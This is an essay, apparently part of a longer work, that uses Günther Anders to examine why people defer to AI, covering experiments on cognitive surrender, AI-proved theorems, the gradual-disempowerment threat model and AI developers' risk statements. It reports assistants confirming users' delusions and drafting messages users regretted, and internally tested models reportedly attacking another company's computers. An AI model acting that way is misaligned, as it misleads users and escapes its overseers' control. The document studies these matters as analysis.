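Anders thought that people who feel inferior to machines stop trusting themselves to decide. His main example, the story of General MacArthur and the "electric brain", is not historically reliable. But people now ask AI systems for answers every day, and psychologists can observe them doing it. Several writers have used Anders to explain why these people defer so readily.

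### From comparison to surrender

The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2019), in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*, applied both of Anders's ideas to AI. She objects to talk of AI as an incredible miracle or an incredible horror, in which humans end up as data components at best and relics at worst. She wants people to exercise their moral imagination so that their capacity for responsibility doesn't atrophy. But someone who lets a machine decide because he is busy loses as much practice as someone who does so because he is ashamed of his own judgement, so Schwarz's warning could be right even if shame doesn't cause the deference.

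Two 2026 essays from Political Theology rely more on shame. *Technological Totalitarianism* describes people who judge themselves by the speed and precision of machines until the human looks like the weakest link. It suggests that this shame may have led people to build a thinking machine. *On the Soul and Its Discontents* says that in front of AI, or even a spell checker, we go blank and find ourselves "almost automatically deferring" to what we take to be more accurate, faster and better than anything we could do, "and certainly: easier". But someone who feels no shame may also defer because an answer is more accurate or easier to get, and the essay's own description includes both of these reasons.

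The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski calls AI the fourth insult to humanity. Freud had counted three: Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin gave us animal ancestors, and Freud found that the unconscious drives us. According to UKLitag's *The Fourth Offence*, a summary of Safranski's book, AI undermines the belief that our minds make us special. Schütt (2026), in *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten* ("How we humanise AI and devalue ourselves in the process"), presents Safranski's complaint that we meet AI too naively and submissively. Humanising AI is nearly the opposite of what Anders described. T., the man who lowered his eyes at the technical exhibition, looked up to the machines because they were *not* human, so someone who obeys a chatbot because it sounds like a wise friend is making a different mistake.

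An insult can also make people defiant. The investor Albert Wenger (2026), in *Book Review*, complains that Safranski defends the superiority of human intelligence without arguing for it. If that is fair, the insult led Safranski to deny that the machine had outdone him rather than defer to it.

Reverence might also explain the deference. In the interview *KI* (2026), the philosopher Claudia Paganini discusses her thesis that AI is becoming a new deity, and an almost self-chosen *Unmündigkeit*, Kant's word for letting others do your thinking. Few believers are ashamed of not being gods, yet they defer to one, so people could defer to AI without shame too.

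Shame explains deference only if people compare themselves with the machine, feel the difference as a defect in themselves, and give up their judgement *because* of that feeling. The last step is doubtful, because shame as Anders defined it makes people turn away, and T. didn't ask the machines for advice. Anders does offer a way from shame to deference when he says that T. has "deserted" to the camp of the devices, since a man who despises his own judgement may as well use theirs. So shame could make people either avoid AI or obey it, and Anders gives no rule for predicting which.

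### Simpler reasons to defer

People may defer to a machine because it is right more often than they are, because deferring saves them effort, or because somebody requires it. A bank clerk who must justify in writing any departure from the computer's recommendation will seldom depart from it, whatever she thinks of herself. These reasons can be told apart from shame, at least in principle, because each should lead people to defer more or less under different conditions.

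| Reason for deferring | People should defer more when | People should defer less when |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the machine has a better record | they see it make mistakes |
| Effort | the task is tedious and little depends on it | a right answer pays |
| Orders | an employer demands or measures it | nobody checks |
| Shame | they have just failed at something the machine does well | they regain their self-respect, though the machine is as good and as easy to use as before |

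A person may defer for several of these reasons at once. To show that shame contributes to deference, a researcher would have to change how people feel about themselves while keeping the machine's accuracy and convenience the same.

### Aversion and appreciation

The early experiments were about statistical formulas. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and let them bet on either a human forecast or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they judged it more harshly for these than they judged a person for worse ones. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. If people had felt inferior to the model, they should have judged themselves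 more harshly than they judged it.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In one task, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. But this preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. If shame caused the preference, we would expect it to be strongest there, because people are comparing the machine with themselves. Professional forecasters, who had the most reason to feel threatened by an algorithm, relied on its advice less than amateurs did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

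People may well treat a chatbot differently from these formulas, because a chatbot gives reasons, in good prose and on almost any subject, while the formulas produced only a number.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of a well-known kind. In a typical one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

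People opened the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. People who worked alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those who had the assistant solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Those with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, at 77.0 out of 100 against 65.3, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person stops working out an answer and adopts the machine's as his own.

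The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how submissive people were. The assistant's wrong answer was one that many people give unaided, so some of those counted as following it would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. If the assistant affected only the people who opened it, it reduced their correct answers by about 27 in every 100 consultations, which is still a large effect.

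Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, and that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. They didn't ask whether people felt inferior, and trust needn't involve shame. Passengers can trust an aeroplane enough to sleep on it without feeling inferior to it. The result for intelligence fits nearly every explanation, because people who are worse at puzzles have more reason to feel inferior, but they also have more to gain from help and find the work harder.

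In another study, with 450 people, some participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without money or feedback. Effort and accuracy can both explain this, since the money made thinking worthwhile and the feedback exposed the assistant's mistakes. Shaw and Nave changed the two together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Shame explains the result less well, because twenty cents seems too little to overcome the conviction that one's own judgement is worthless, though seeing the machine fail might help.

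The wish to save effort does not explain everything either. Participants in Shaw and Nave's study opened the assistant on 49.9 per cent of trials when they had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and on 53.9 per cent when they had no time limit. If people used it to save effort, one might expect them to use it more when hurried, though typing out a question also takes time.

Research on schoolchildren and students gives more support to the idea that people defer to AI to save effort. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them, and that the pattern depended on age and supervision. Calculators and search engines had saved a great deal of work without a comparable loss. A student who uses AI to avoid homework has an obvious reason to behave differently when a teacher is in the room, but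 it is harder to see why the teacher's presence would make him less ashamed of being outdone by a machine.

A survey published by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in 2025 has the result that best fits Anders's view. The researchers collected 936 examples of AI use on the job from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. So self-doubt and deference seem to go together. But the survey relied on self-reports, and self-doubt may be accurate. Someone who knows no Portuguese should have no confidence in his own Portuguese translation, and he will probably accept the machine's without feeling ashamed.

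*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received a model's advice were less willing to say that they didn't know, even though they were paid for accuracy and the model answered almost every test question wrongly. If they had felt incompetent beside the machine, they ought to have admitted ignorance more readily. Along with the raised confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments, this result suggests that an AI's answer often makes people feel more capable than they are.

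### Do people feel outdone?

People expect AI to outperform them. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants estimated how many of 12 trivia questions they would get right, and how many an AI or another person would. On average, they put the AI 3.0 points above themselves and the other person 0.8 points above. Expecting even a large gap doesn't mean finding it painful, since hardly anyone minds that a dictionary contains more words than they know.

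*It's better than me*, a survey of 121 adults, tested whether people who often use chatbots have lower self-esteem about their own performance, on the theory that they would compare themselves with the chatbots. It found no significant link. But with a sample this small, a correlation weaker than about 0.18 would not have counted as significant, so the survey could easily have missed a slight effect.

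*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) comes closest to measuring felt inferiority directly. Participants read about receiving help at work from ChatGPT or from a human colleague called Taylor, then rated statements such as "Makes me question my competence" from 1 to 7. In a second study, the assistant either waited for a request, offered help, or provided a finished draft without being asked. Uninvited help could make people feel threatened, and when it did, they were less inclined to accept it. In this case, doubt about one's competence went with resisting the machine's help. However, participants only imagined the situation, and it is easier to refuse help in an imagined situation than when facing a real deadline.

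Anders also held that anyone who hands a decision to a device hands over his responsibility with it. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people took more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI system than with a colleague. Participants pictured checking loan applications at a bank alongside one or the other, and divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured threat to self-worth, with three questions, and ruled it out as the reason for the difference.

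Nobody seems to have measured comparison, shame and deference in the same people. Researchers could give all participants the same assistant and tell them truthfully how often it is right. Before starting, half would lose to it at an unrelated game and the other half would watch it lose. If those who lost then accepted more of its bad advice, the difference would be hard to explain by accuracy or effort, and it would be the first good experimental evidence for Anders's view.

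### Ashamed of using AI

Researchers have found plenty of shame connected with AI, mostly shame before other people. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll published four experiments in 2025, with more than 4,400 participants. Compared with people who imagined using an ordinary software tool at work, those who imagined using an AI tool expected others to think them lazier and less competent. Other participants did judge AI users that way, though less so when AI was clearly useful for the job. In *Understanding AI Stigma*, Goh, Yap and Hartanto (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure this prejudice, using responses from 1,426 people in the United States and Singapore. Chan (2025) describes "AI guilt" partly as the fear of what others will think.

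This is almost the reverse of Promethean shame. Anders's worker is ashamed because he can't match the machine, whereas the office worker in Reif's experiments is ashamed because he let a machine do what he should have done himself. He still judges himself by a human standard. The same is true of people who do creative work. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) found that they reported more guilt and shame about work they had made with AI than about work they had made without it, and that they considered the AI-assisted work less authentic and less creative. If they judged themselves by the machine's standard, as Anders's worker does, one would expect them to be ashamed of the work they had made alone.

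It is unclear whether such shame makes people use AI more or less. Cipriani, Menicucci and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Responses to AI Use*, devised a nine-item scale and found that people with more "AI shame" used AI more often, while people with more guilt or impostor feelings used it less. Heavy users have more occasions to be ashamed of using AI, so the first result may not support Anders. The results for impostor feelings, which are closer to a sense of inferiority, suggest the opposite of his view. Among students in Tennessee, Dodson and Henniger (2026), in *Guilt In the Use of Generative AI By University Students*, also found less guilt in those who used AI more for schoolwork. These students may have become used to relying on AI, or students who never felt guilty may have used it more from the start.

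*Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of computing students, does suggest how shame could keep deference going. The students felt ashamed of their AI use in front of classmates and family. One described being caught by a sister, who said, "Oh no, not that." Some were also frustrated with themselves even when nobody had objected and the course allowed what they did, and one spoke of regret and lost confidence. Their shame didn't help them control how they used AI. If a student who has lost confidence turns to AI again, they have even less reason to believe they could manage alone. Anders's engineers are in a similar loop, falling further behind with every device they build to help them keep up. But the students' loop begins with reliance on the machine and doesn't require admiration for it.

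### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians are a good test because in 2026 AI systems publicly outdid them at the thing they are proudest of, with proofs that a computer could check. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Whether they can had been one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consisted of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When Gamburd, a mathematician, wrote about the proof soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all.

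Gamburd is angry and mournful, but he doesn't sound ashamed. He says that for three centuries mathematicians understood whatever they certified, with a handful of disputed exceptions, and that proofs can now be certified without being understood. He quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that understanding a theory takes more than knowing that no obstacle blocks the route. By that standard the machine's proof falls short, at least until somebody understands it. Gamburd also fears that mathematicians will start to keep their work secret from AI companies, as they would guard it from a thief.

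Others are cheerful. Diego Córdoba had spent years on related equations with Luis Martínez-Zoroa. When asked what he had to set against ChatGPT and Claude, he answered "Yo tengo a Luis" ("I have Luis"), and added that the two work with pencil and paper. Tristan Buckmaster explained an earlier, AI-assisted result to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call, which Tao called "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI.

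Some mathematicians admit that the machine was better. Levent Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI in November, wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. That month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog quotes their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their part as checking, simplifying and clarifying. Unlike T., who hid his hands, these mathematicians made the admission under their own names. Alpöge works for the company that made the AI, so he may also have felt some of the pride that Anders allowed to inventors.

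Anders would say that they were hiding their shame. An exchange between Peter Sarnak and his former student Jacob Tsimerman makes this somewhat plausible. When AI began to solve problems from school olympiads, Sarnak observed that this showed more about the competitions than about the machines. Tsimerman asked him what AI would have to do before he took it seriously. Sarnak has since proposed a test in which a machine with no access to existing mathematics has to settle a famous conjecture of Ramanujan's, and he expects it to fail. A sceptic could suspect that he keeps demanding more of AI to protect human pride. But if so, he is refusing to defer to it, so even if he is secretly ashamed, his shame doesn't lead to the deference that Anders's account needs it to explain.

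These are mostly eminent people with secure jobs, and they chose their words for the public. A doctoral student who learns that an AI has solved her thesis problem is in a position more like that of the worker at the conveyor belt, and she may feel differently.

Mathematicians certainly know shame of the ordinary kind. Ernest and Ink (2026), in *Shame and the Axiology of Mathematics*, argue that it plays a large part in how people practise and learn the subject, because it is tied to standards of rigour. ("Alice Ink" is ChatGPT. Paul Ernest lists it as his co-author and adds notes on how they produced the paper, which is a fairly shameless thing to do.)

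STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a rule that may put this ordinary shame to use. Its committee explains in *STOC 2027* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, even to find a proof, but one of them has to explain the work on video, and the submissions are public under their names. An author who got lost in his own argument on camera would be ashamed before colleagues, which gives him a reason to keep thinking, though he could instead memorise an explanation written by an AI. The rule hasn't deterred many people so far, since the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the usual number.

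### When deference is reasonable

Suppose a doctor reads scans correctly 85 per cent of the time and a machine does so 95 per cent of the time. She will be right 95 per cent of the time if she always accepts the machine's reading, but only 85 per cent of the time if she overrules it whenever they disagree. She can do better than the machine only if she can tell when it is wrong.

Even Shaw and Nave's sabotaged assistant passes this test, though barely. People who had it averaged about 51 per cent across the puzzles it got right and those it got wrong, compared with 46 per cent for people who worked alone. The advantage disappeared when people were given money and feedback as incentives. They then averaged 63.3 per cent with the assistant available and 64.2 per cent on the one puzzle they did without it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be the best policy where the machine is statistically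 better. In everyday life, assistants are not instructed to give wrong answers to puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and a current model will seldom get one wrong. Many of the people who followed the assistant were probably applying a sensible habit to one that the experimenters had set up to mislead them.

In mathematics, deferring to a machine about whether a theorem is true can be safer still, because anyone with a computer can rerun the check. This reason for deferring doesn't extend to why the theorem is true or whether it was worth proving. A machine like the one in the MacArthur story has no track record on moral questions, so deferring to it on them would be unreasonable, whether people did so from shame, laziness or admiration for its arithmetic.

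The philosopher Markus Gabriel is more hopeful about AI and morality. In Frank's newspaper interview, *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, he says that AI systems are so much more efficient than humans that we can never catch up. He seems untroubled by this and thinks AI can improve our moral judgement. That may well be true if it points out a person or a consequence we had overlooked and we then decide for ourselves.

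But in making this calculation, the doctor assumes that her skill will stay the same. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Relying on the machine may have been the right choice for each patient, but it also gave the doctor less practice at noticing what the machine missed.

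## Whether the gap explains gradual loss of human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their own societies through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do what people used to do. In this scenario, no AI system has to seize control or plot against anyone, and each may do exactly what its owner asked. The paper explains the loss of control by competition and doesn't need the Promethean gap, although the gap looks like a natural explanation for a harm that nobody intends.

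### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These institutions also depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and obey the law, so they can't neglect people completely. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is hard to appreciate because we have never seen what happens without it.

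In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking. If it does, companies that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't, and most income will no longer go to workers. Students who see this coming will have less reason to learn a profession, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

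People might still live well on dividends or state payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, they couldn't compete with AI systems for land and energy, and would struggle to afford necessities even in a rich economy.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. An idea needs people to believe it and pass it on, so a belief that ruins whole communities tends to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could write, spread and refine among themselves would lack this safeguard.

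States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same. If it also automated its army, it would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions can corrupt one another as well as keep one another in check, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes. Even a sensible remedy can backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, people can eat, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Losses in one area therefore speed up losses in the others, until people have too little influence left to reverse them.

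### Would people let it happen?

People would presumably notice some of this and try to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that every remedy has drawbacks. A law that makes companies keep humans in charge costs them money, and the more it costs, the harder they will try to get round it. A country that passes such a law may also fall behind one that doesn't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees and writes that all known options "seem horrible".

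Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they underrate resistance. He says that in their scenario all feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He calls this technological determinism, which critics have also accused Anders of. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may or may not walk through. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI, and countries that adopt it at different speeds. He also suggests that the greatest upheaval could come from what people expect of AI, before it is as powerful as they fear, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

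This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and propose remedies such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect competition to weaken these. They cite Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military rivalry can determine the overall outcome even if everyone is free, for a while, to choose otherwise. That is a kind of determinism, but the pressure comes from rivalry between people rather than from technology. Neither side estimates whether resistance would grow faster than dependence shrinks.

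A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so the conflicts that Jedlička expects would do the most good early, which is also when fewer people have lost their jobs and the danger is easier to dismiss.

Another objection is that people will keep their influence because they will own the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to the industrialists. The landowners didn't starve, so their history makes it plausible that owners could lose influence while staying comfortable, but it is poor evidence that they would become unable to feed themselves.

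AI systems that faithfully serve their users can still speed up the loss of human control. If a company can beat its rivals by employing fewer people, an AI that serves it faithfully will help it do so. Faithful systems might also protect their users, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that could argue for people's interests.

### A million and a half conversations

Most of this concerns the future, but researchers can already look for signs of people giving up influence over their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

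They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. It could leave him with false beliefs, lead him to make moral judgements that aren't really his, or lead him to act against his own values. They didn't count every lost skill or every case of deference. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered in this sense.

To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. The ratings describe a conversation's *potential* to disempower, because it is seldom clear from a transcript what the user truly values or did next.

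Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might, for example, confirm a delusion, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

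Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720 in this sample) and against their own values in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with "it wasn't me" a typical comment. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing them.

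These figures are probably too low, since a user who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" that a person would have called "severe" counts as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that a few such differences could change their rate a good deal. The study also covers only one company's product in one week, and most people now use newer models.

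Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Their share of rated conversations also seems to have risen between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though different people may have started giving feedback.

The users' approval fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because people who like what is happening won't resist it, and a company that trains its models on their approval may produce more of it. But even if every conversation with an AI were honest and helpful, people could still lose their wages and their influence over the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the conversations and these losses. If people working with AI produce more than people working alone, but their work reflects their own values less, competition will spread that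 kind of work.

The study supports Anders less, because the Promethean gap is about people who know the truth but fail to take it in, and a man whose chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him has a false belief.

### Anders and the argument from competition

Anders, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a harm that builds up through ordinary work without anyone having to intend it. They also agree that a technology gets harder to avoid as more people adopt it. Political Theology describes people who take up AI "at first reluctantly, then for convenience, then enthusiastically", while resistance becomes increasingly cumbersome. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that people will find it hard to avoid AI once everyone else talks, works and entertains themselves through it.

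Anders and *Gradual Disempowerment* differ about what the people involved know. Anders's clerk stamps papers without asking what they are for, and might stop if he could picture the result. A manager who replaces her staff with AI knows what she is doing and why. She could read the paper, agree with all of it and still replace them, because her firm would otherwise lose its customers to a rival.

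Anders also worried mostly about people who work as part of the machine, such as the worker at the conveyor belt. In the letter to Klaus Eichmann, he warns that we may have to serve as "machine-parts, raw materials or virtual waste". Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the last of these, people for whom the economy has no further use and who, unlike the worker at the conveyor belt, cannot halt it by stopping work.

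The danger also differs in size. Anders called events supraliminal when they are too large to take in. Gradual disempowerment has almost the opposite difficulty, because it consists of hiring decisions, software purchases and changes to the tax code, each too small to alarm anyone. The result might be too large to imagine, but nobody has to decide on it. Kulveit and colleagues sound like Anders when they say it may bring harms we can't easily conceive of or recognise in advance, but they mean that the harms would be unfamiliar, and people can learn to recognise unfamiliar things.

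Competition is also a better explanation of why technology seems to drive history than Anders's rule that what can be made must be made. Kulveit and colleagues quote a more careful rule from MacInnes and colleagues, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". In this version, rivals enforce the rule by winning against anyone who doesn't follow it, so there can be exceptions where rivalry is weak.

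### What the gap could add

A simple calculation shows where the gap might still matter. Suppose ten companies each consider handing their decisions over to AI. A company that does so gains 3, but the resulting loss of human influence leaves the owners of all ten companies, including its own, 1 worse off each. Whatever the others do, each company is 2 better off if it hands over its decisions. If all ten do, each gains 3 and loses 10, so they all end up 7 worse off than if none had. This will happen even if the owners foresee every number, so it doesn't require a failure of imagination.

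Suppose the owners can vote on a ban that binds all ten companies. If they give the loss its full weight, they will vote for the ban, since breaking even is better than losing 7. But if they feel only a fifth of it, a loss of 10 seems like 2, so going ahead seems to leave each of them 1 better off, and they vote the ban down. Competition explains why no company stops on its own, but the gap could explain why the owners reject a ban that would leave them all better off.

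They might also reject a ban because they expect a rival to cheat, or because some of them gain so much that they really would be better off without it. So a failure to agree isn't evidence of the gap unless these reasons can be ruled out, which is seldom possible in politics.

Events in 2026 show how hard this is. In February, staff at AI companies were already warning about AI, but the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress", according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In the months that followed, AI models that companies were testing internally attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. By November, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and published an accord on superintelligence.

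Anders might say that one real break-in moved people who had been unable to imagine the end of the world. But a break-in is also good evidence that the warnings were right, so even a politician who could imagine the end of the world would have had reason to wait for one before acting. Either way, politicians' indifference lasted less than a year, which makes it look more like inattention than a fixed limit of the mind.

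### Developers who warn and build

AI developers are a hard case for any theory of this kind, because they describe the danger in detail and keep building. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that, within two weeks, both companies published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed to go public.

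These developers mostly fear that they will lose control of an AI system or that someone will use one for an attack. They say less about the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their case still shows how people behave when they think their own work could end in catastrophe.

Anders would say that AI executives know the risks without feeling them, and some employees say something similar about their bosses. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and several think that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are.

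Others report the opposite. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September to warn about the dangers of AI. He wrote in a post that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, publicly agreed with him. Another researcher, Sam Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026).

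So at least some of these people are afraid, and "apocalypse blindness" doesn't describe them. Anders could still defend the gap, because these people expect to die too, and fear for oneself doesn't show that anyone can feel the same fear for millions of others.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes more personally about AI's benefits than about its risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why AI matters to him by mentioning his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and his own early cancer. He presents the risks as a list: loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Nobody can name the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a chief executive has other reasons to begin with a hopeful story, though Anders would have seized on the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second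 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that Amodei seems to feel obliged to begin with one.

**They feel it, but competition keeps them building.** Marks himself says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear has some basis. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic's refusal hurt its own business but didn't stop the department from getting AI from a competitor.

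But companies can slow down a little. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model in August because of possible cybersecurity risks, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If Amodei and the forecasters are both right, a company can give up much of its lead and hardly delay the danger, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect.

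"Bound" may also be too kind a word. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. It was preparing to sell shares and talking of a market worth $30 trillion. Someone who profits this much from a race isn't simply forced into it. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and he is easier to believe because he had just given up his job. But a company can be sincerely worried and still prefer the conclusion that lets it carry on.

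**They judge the benefits worth the risk.** *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Competition can explain only the first of these, since someone who was merely trapped in a race would be glad to see everyone stop. Amodei wants governments and companies to slow the race down together, but he also wants AI's benefits, chiefly in medicine and science, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

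He thinks developers can make the risks of AI very small by making the right choices, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also thinks a careful company can shame or tempt its rivals into copying it. He admits that a company sets a stronger example when it leads the field, but that its lead also speeds everyone up. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

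Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the hopeful part more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, he would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Lifland and Amodei both take the possible catastrophe seriously, but they disagree about how quickly researchers can learn to make AI safe and about what China would do. Imagining the catastrophe more vividly would not settle those disagreements.

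The last of the three explanations fits Amodei's own words best, though he clearly feels competitive pressure too. Competition fits what Marks says about the companies. The gap has the least direct evidence but is the hardest to rule out, because a person who gives too little weight to billions of deaths will sincerely say that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Two questions could help to separate the explanations. The first is whether a developer would stop if every rival verifiably stopped. If so, competition was keeping him from stopping. If he would carry on, the second question is what risk of killing a million people, and what risk of killing everyone, he would accept for the same benefits. Someone who accepts a 1 per cent risk of a million deaths, and counts every death equally, should accept only about a 0.0001 per cent risk of eight billion deaths. If he gives nearly the same figure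 for both, he is treating the end of humanity as about as bad as the destruction of one city, as Anders would have predicted.
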